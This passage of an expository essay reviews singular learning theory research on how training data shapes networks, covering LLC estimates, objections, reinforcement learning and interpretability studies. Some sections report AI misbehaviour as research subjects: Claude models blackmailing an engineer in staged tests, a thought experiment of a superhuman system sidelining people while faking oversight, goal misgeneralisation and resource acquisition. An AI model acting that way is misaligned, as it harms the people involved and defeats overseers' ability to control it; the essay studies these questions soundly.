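Other explanations of the detour are possible. Carroll and colleagues mention work by Nguyen and Reddy on a related classification task, where the general method appears first because networks learn it faster. The experiment did not rule out a similar cause here. I think it is good evidence that the detour happens, and moderate evidence that the trade-off between loss and complexity causes it.

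### The argument for alignment

A month later, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues used this result in their case that alignment needs a science of how data shapes networks.

Their argument starts from the claim that models can perform equally well on the training data while computing different things. To support it, they need networks that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Ridge regression and the specialised solution are a rough example, since both do well on the training tasks but give different answers on new ones, although their training losses aren't equal. Farrugia-Roberts's small networks fit less well, because equivalent parameters there compute the same function on every input.

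The next step attributes differences in generalisation to differences in internal algorithms. This must be true in one sense, since a network's outputs come from its internal computation. But it is contested whether that computation has enough structure for researchers to find and use to predict behaviour. The induction heads are some evidence that it does, because they formed as the language model became better at using earlier text. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between structure and generalisation still lacks a clear mathematical account.

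If both steps hold, testing alone can't assure safety, because a test covers a limited set of inputs and a widely used AI system will receive others. The regression model of Hoogland and colleagues is a small example. In stages 3 and 4 it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on those with unusually large inputs, so tests on typical sequences alone would have missed the decline.

The next step in the argument concerns how developers align models. They fine-tune on examples of good behaviour, train on people's preferences between answers, or have a model learn from a written constitution. Each method changes the data or feedback that the model learns from, which training then turns into internal structure and, in turn, behaviour. This describes current practice, so it needs little experimental support. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning complicates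 the description, because the model's own actions affect what data it sees.

Suppose, finally, that the developers get the data exactly right. They supply a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, and the aligned behaviour is the unique solution with the lowest loss. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that follows the specifications on most inputs may, like solution A, have a lower λ than the aligned solution. If training resembles Bayesian updating, it may reach the shortcut first and perhaps stay there.

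Carroll and colleagues' experiment supports only part of this. Its transformers approached a simpler, less accurate solution before a more accurate one. But the simpler solution was the general method, which most users would probably prefer, and nobody measured whether aligned behaviour has a higher λ than a shortcut. The runs with 362 or more tasks most closely resemble the feared outcome, since they stayed with the simpler solution to the end, but the theory explains those runs least well.

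Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also worry about patterns in the data that nobody intends to teach. In their thought experiment, a superhuman system might learn that people make comparatively poor decisions, and sideline them while keeping the appearance of human oversight. They also point out that others have easily undone safety fine-tuning, which suggests to them that it makes only shallow changes. This is an observed weakness, but it doesn't show that degeneracy is the cause.

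They conclude that alignment requires learning to interpret a network's structure and to shape it by choosing data for the structure it will produce. Developers also use data to make models more capable, so anyone who could shape structure reliably could use the skill for that too. This strengthens a concern that a commenter on *Announcing Timaeus* had already raised, that interpretability might lead to dangerously powerful systems long before people understood them well enough.

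In *Announcing Timaeus*, the founders accepted that progress in the theory might speed up AI capabilities. They said they were seeking advice and promised to have "institutional forms" in place to handle the risk by the end of their current round of research. They also said that scientists would become interested in alignment anyway as the dangers became clearer, so recruiting mattered for when those scientists started and what they worked on. That is a reasonable defence of recruiting scientists, but it doesn't address whether the research is safe to publish.

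### Is trial and error enough?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues considered two objections to their position. One is that the necessary understanding may be out of reach, in which case the effort would be better spent on safeguards around AI systems and on policy. They replied that researchers had already found interpretable structure in large language models, but conceded that researchers might still be unable to understand models as well as safety requires.

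The other objection is that trial and error has worked so far and may continue to. They reply with an analogy to steam engines, which people built by tinkering until higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents and made thermodynamics necessary for safety. The analogy makes the worry plausible, but it can't show that AI has reached, or will reach, the point where tinkering fails.

Later work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives some evidence on both sides. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in staged scenarios that offer it an unethical way to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests. The team first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well, but the rate fell only to 15%. Training on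 responses that also included ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses lowered it to about 1%.

However, training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. In a different dataset, a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training on this dataset matched the 1% result with 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million, and produced the best overall score on an audit. The released models differed in a similar way. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios close to the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

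This supports the claim about testing more strongly than the regression experiments do, because it concerns alignment in a widely used AI system. Two models with the same good score generalised differently. But Kutasov and colleagues found the better dataset by trying many and checking the results on other tests, without a theory of degeneracy, which counts in favour of trial and error. They also admit that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, which limits how well they can predict the effects in new settings, and that their audits can't rule out catastrophic behaviour. They report no LLC estimates, so we don't know whether λ would have distinguished the model trained close to the test from the one trained to give advice.

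## 2025–2026: objections about real networks and tests in new settings

Skalse had asked whether a low λ implies a simple function. Dmitry Vaintrob, who has also studied LLC estimates in trained networks, asked whether λ describes large networks at all. Vaintrob's forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, from about 2025, accepts Watanabe's theorems and grants that networks learn in a roughly Bayesian way. Its objections therefore apply even to an ideal Bayesian learner and don't depend on the gap between Bayesian updating and gradient descent.

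### Too little data and inexact singularities

One objection is that the free energy formula holds in the limit of unlimited data, and large networks have so many parameters that the terms it omits may be enormous at any realistic dataset size n. Vaintrob argues that, in the worst case, the formula becomes reliable only when n is exponential in some power of the number of parameters.

The other objection is that λ depends on the exact shape of the loss at its minimum, and a tiny mismatch between the network and the data can change that shape. In the two-unit tanh network described earlier, data from 2 tanh(x) gave λ = 5/4. If the data come from 2 tanh(x) + 0.001 tanh(3x) instead, the best solution needs both units and λ rises to 2. With noise of variance 1, leaving out the extra term raises the loss by less than 0.000001. A learner with ten thousand examples can't detect the term, so its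 posterior is almost the same as before. The true λ is therefore a poor guide to the posterior here, although an estimate made with ten thousand examples would still be near 5/4.

Vaintrob gives two examples where the theory seems to fail. In the first, a network learns to add numbers modulo a fixed number, as on a clock face. Such networks often memorise their training examples and generalise only much later, which researchers call grokking. Mean field theory, a method borrowed from physics, treats each unit's incoming weights as a random draw from one shared distribution. The network's answers are approximately right because errors average out over many units. To first order, each unit contributes a fixed amount to the free energy, found by integrating over the distribution. This amount need not be rational, whereas λ must be.

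Vaintrob reports that experiments confirm these predictions, but acknowledges that mean field theory is itself an approximation. A noisy estimate also can't show whether a number is rational. More importantly, the free energy formula measures the posterior's weight around individual minima, but here the weight doesn't come from the surroundings of any one minimum.

The second example is a two-layer linear network that learns to factor a target matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches inputs along each of its main directions. If some are exactly zero, the solutions are degenerate and the theory gives a definite λ, as long as n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value. But in the weight matrices of real networks, the singular values fall off gradually, with the i-th value scaling roughly as i^(−α) for α between 0.3 and 0.5.

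With α = 0.4, the 100th singular value is 0.1585 and the 101st is 0.1579. Counting the first hundred as clearly nonzero requires n to be much larger than 40, and counting the rest as zero requires n to be much smaller than 40. Moving the cutoff doesn't help, because there is no gap anywhere in the singular values. Vaintrob says the theory even predicts the wrong growth rate for the free energy here, but leaves out most of the mathematics. Lau and colleagues checked their estimates on deep linear networks, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the theoretical λ for those networks assumes that the target has an exact rank.

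### A network that learns zero

In a later post, *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob chose a case that favours the theory. A network with 128 tanh units and no biases learns a target that is exactly zero, so the singularity is exact too. Vaintrob splits the network's output into Hermite polynomials, a standard family of curves that become more intricate as their index k rises. The k-th curve's contribution to the loss shrinks like e^(−π√k), so it is undetectable until n reaches about e^(π√k). Each detectable curve adds at most 1/2 to the LLC estimate.

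Vaintrob took λ to be 64. At least 128 curves would then have to matter, and since tanh produces only odd-numbered curves, k would have to reach 255, which requires about 6 × 10²¹ examples. Vaintrob also expected the estimate to keep growing as the square of log n over the realistic range. The results of a sampling experiment were consistent with this, though Vaintrob cautioned that such sampling is notoriously finicky.

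A reader replied that λ is much lower than 64. Watanabe had made the same point by email, and Vaintrob accepted it. To see why, shrink every incoming weight to size t and balance the outgoing weights so that the first i terms of the output's power series nearly cancel. Counting volumes gives, for h units,

λ ≤ (h + i(i + 1)) / (4i + 2).

For h = 128 and i = 11, the bound is about 5.7. A dozen curves are enough to reach that, so Vaintrob's counting argument now rules out the limit only up to a few million examples. The argument is much weaker for a network of this size but gets stronger with width, and Vaintrob maintained that the fundamental problem remains. The reader was inclined to agree, but pointed out that λ doesn't grow with width in a two-layer linear network, and Vaintrob conceded that case.

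Vaintrob accepts LLC estimates as well-grounded measures of degeneracy at a given amount of data. In work with Nina Panickssery, the estimate tracked the description length of the algorithms that networks learned for modular addition, both when they memorised and when they generalised. Vaintrob would describe such estimates in the language of physics without claiming that singularities explain them, but does expect singularities to matter in small, separable parts of a network.

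Timaeus does not seem to have published a direct reply. One reader of the later post suggested a paper by Zhongtian Chen and Murfet on how LLC estimates depend on an effective version of the loss. Vaintrob liked the paper but thought it addressed a different issue. Elliott and four colleagues (four of the five work at Timaeus) ignore the formula's smaller terms. Like Murfet earlier, they leave it to experiments to show whether this is reasonable, which is fair as long as the experiments could count against the theory.

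### From loss to regret

Elliott and colleagues, including Farrugia-Roberts, extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. They replaced the loss with the regret G(w), which is how far the expected reward of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) falls short of the best possible. A parameter's posterior weight is then proportional to φ(w) e^(−nG_n(w)), where G_n is the regret estimated from n recorded episodes.

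An agent's own behaviour determines which episodes it sees, so a plain average over old episodes would describe its old policies. Elliott and colleagues correct for this by weighting each episode by how likely the candidate policy is to produce it, relative to the policy that did. If an episode has two actions, and the old policy chose each with probability 0.25 where the candidate would choose it with probability 0.5, the episode counts four times. They prove that the free energy then has the familiar form,

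F ≈ nG + λ log n,

with λ now measured on the regret instead of the loss.

The proof assumes that no episode the agent can reach earns more than the best expected return from its starting point. This holds if actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails when outcomes depend on chance. If the best policy wins a prize half the time, for example, every winning episode earns more than the expected return. For policies that are only locally optimal, the proof also needs a condition on the variance of the regret estimates, which has to be checked case by case. These are the simple, inferior policies that an agent should pass through early in training, so the theorem's guarantee is weakest for the policies that matter most to the prediction. Using the true regret in the formula instead of an estimate avoids the variance condition.

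The test used a 13 by 13 grid with walls around the edge, in which a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese. The mouse and cheese could be in any two different cells of the 121 open ones, which gives 121 × 120 = 14,520 possible states, few enough to compute the regret exactly. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner with probability 0.4 and otherwise in a random cell. The team trained a convolutional network by ordinary policy gradients, a form of gradient descent on the regret, and estimated the LLC in 25 runs with different random seeds.

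| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Heads for the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The regret stayed nearly level within each phase. Between phases, it dropped sharply while the LLC estimate jumped, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". In the second half of phase 3, the LLC fell gradually in every run although the behaviour hardly changed. They attribute the fall to gradient descent finding simpler representations of the same policy. Hoogland and colleagues had seen similar falls in their transformers.

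The team also varied the discount on delayed rewards. With a lighter discount, a slow route to the cheese loses less reward, so the phase 1 policy has less regret and the formula predicts a later switch. The agents did take longer to leave phase 1, and in some settings they skipped phase 2. However, a smaller difference in regret may also give gradient descent a weaker signal, which would delay the switch even if λ had no effect.

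This is good evidence that stagewise learning with a rising LLC occurs outside supervised learning, but weaker evidence for the theory's explanation of it. The predictions were qualitative, and the team chose the settings for the LLC comparison to maximise the share of runs with two transitions. The link from the posterior to gradient descent also remains unproved.

### What the gridworld implies for safety

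An agent that stopped training in phase 2 would look competent whenever the cheese was in the corner, but a count of positions shows that it would reach randomly placed cheese only about 29% of the time. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent has learned to pursue something that merely coincided with the intended goal. On Elliott and colleagues' account, an early policy may work in a fundamentally different way from a good one. They contrast this with the common assumption that training gradually refines a policy, so that an imperfect agent is an unfinished version of a good one. Under the rule for when the posterior switches between solutions, it can keep favouring a simple misaligned policy while the difference in λ exceeds n / log n times the difference in regret.

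The LLC estimates for phases 2 and 3 differ by about 203. At a million episodes n / log n is about 72,400, so a gap of that size would favour the simpler policy only if its extra regret were below 0.003, where a full reward is 1. The corner-seeking policy's extra regret is far higher, so the theory predicts that long training will remove it. The inequality is more worrying for misaligned behaviour that loses almost no reward during training.

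Reward models, which learn to imitate people's preferences between answers, may pick up a simple rule such as "longer is better" for the same reason. Elliott and colleagues also suggest that an agent trained in many environments might find it simpler to acquire resources everywhere than to represent a separate strategy for each. Nobody has measured λ for either kind of policy, so both suggestions remain speculative.

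### Tasks that change during training

The posterior in the reinforcement learning theory still adds up evidence without regard to its order. In *Temporal Task Diversity* (2026), Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues, with Farrugia-Roberts as last author, found a case where the order seems to matter. They returned to in-context linear regression, where transformers trained on a fixed list of M tasks memorise the tasks when M is small but learn ridge regression when M is large. This time, they changed the list during training.

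They did this in two ways, using eight-layer transformers and values of M from 2 to 4,096. In one set of runs, every task t took a small random step at each training step, with the new value proposed as

(1 − η/2) t + √η ξ,

where ξ is a vector of random normal noise and η sets the speed. At η = 0.0001, a task loses half its correlation with its starting value in about 14,000 steps. At η = 0.01, it does so in about 140. In the other set of runs, fresh tasks replaced old ones at random times, so that each of the M places on the list held up to 1,000 different tasks over the run.

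Both kinds of change lowered the value of M at which transformers switched to ridge regression. With 32 tasks, for example, a transformer specialised when the tasks were fixed or drifted at η = 0.0001, but moved towards ridge regression at 0.001 and above. Below the switching point, the transformers memorised new tasks as the list changed. To check this, the team had transformers generate sequences from an empty context, then fitted a linear rule to each sequence to identify the tasks the transformer had learned. At slow drift, these tasks closely matched the current list. The results on the switch average seven training runs per setting, while the main results on tracking the list come from one.

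Ordinary Bayesian updating can't explain this, because its final posterior doesn't depend on the order of the data. Over a long enough run, the drifting tasks cover the full range of possible tasks, for which ridge regression is optimal. A Bayesian learner should therefore end up with ridge regression at every M, yet many transformers followed the specialised solution for hundreds of thousands of steps. The total number of tasks a transformer has seen doesn't explain it either. If 100 tasks in turn fill each place in a list of 32, the total is 3,200, and many transformers specialised even though their totals were above the usual switching point.

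Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues offer two explanations that do fit. Networks forget, so only recent tasks may count, and faster change puts more tasks within a network's memory. Alternatively, training may favour stable solutions. The structure behind ridge regression never has to change, so gradient descent keeps reinforcing it, but gradient descent must keep rebuilding whatever stores the current tasks.

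The first explanation might preserve the trade-off between loss and complexity if the loss covers only recent data. The second would add a bias that neither the loss nor λ captures. The experiment can't separate them because faster change increases both recent diversity and instability. The team suggests cycling through a fixed pool of tasks, which would keep memorisation unstable while limiting the number of tasks used in training. The answer matters for alignment because developers train language models in successive stages on different data, and an account that leaves out order can't predict the effect of rearranging those stages.

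### Interventions and larger models

The alignment argument calls for choosing data to produce a particular internal structure, so researchers need to show that they can both measure that structure and produce it. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet estimated how small changes in the training data would affect the LLC and related quantities, then worked backwards from the effect they wanted to the change in data that would produce it. In a language model with 3 million parameters, giving certain tokens more weight made the induction circuit form sooner, while giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

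They also trained transformers to classify strings of brackets using data that fit two rules equally well. The first rule requires proper nesting, and the second requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so ")(" passes the second but not the first. Reweighting the data to raise the LLC of one solution changed the proportion of transformers that learned each rule. This is more direct evidence than a correlation would be that λ helps predict which solution training finds, though only in small models.

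Einar Urdshals and colleagues estimated LLCs in much larger models in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025). They studied Pythia, a family of language models with publicly released training checkpoints, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compressed the models in several ways, such as storing each weight with fewer bits or replacing a large matrix with a product of smaller ones. LLC estimates correlated closely with how far the models could be compressed, in some cases linearly. Farrugia-Roberts's early papers had linked redundancy to compression in networks with a handful of units. This result suggests that the link also holds in large models, but it doesn't show whether LLC estimates reveal what a model computes. The correlation is partly expected, because rounding a weight and sampling near it both test how much the loss rises when the weight changes.

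Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets. They first identified the circuit responsible without using any geometry, by altering parts of the model and observing the effect. The circuit involves 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Removing the directions in which the circuit records open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing equally many random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

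At the end of training, ranking the 144 components by their LLC estimates gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing each one, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Ji and colleagues then followed the components through 154 checkpoints. When a component became more important, the total curvature of the loss in its weights tended to rise, with a median correlation of 0.51 between the changes. But this was largely a trend across the whole model, since a component's curvature tracked the typical component's importance almost as well as its own. The quantity closest to λ was a count of the directions that the data constrain. It followed changes in importance among components outside the circuit (0.47) but barely within it (0.09), where components had mostly grown stronger along directions that were already constrained.

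Ji and colleagues' measurements also bear on Vaintrob's objections. The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was not measuring the region around the trained solution. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate, and the next correction was typically about 0.03%. The curvatures had no gap between large and small values, much like the singular values in Vaintrob's matrix example, so the count of constrained directions kept rising as the sampling temperature fell and never settled at a fixed λ.

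The bracket strings were also artificial. On brackets in natural text, where the team had not identified the circuit, the correlation between LLC estimates and the effect of removing components fell from 0.64 to 0.16.
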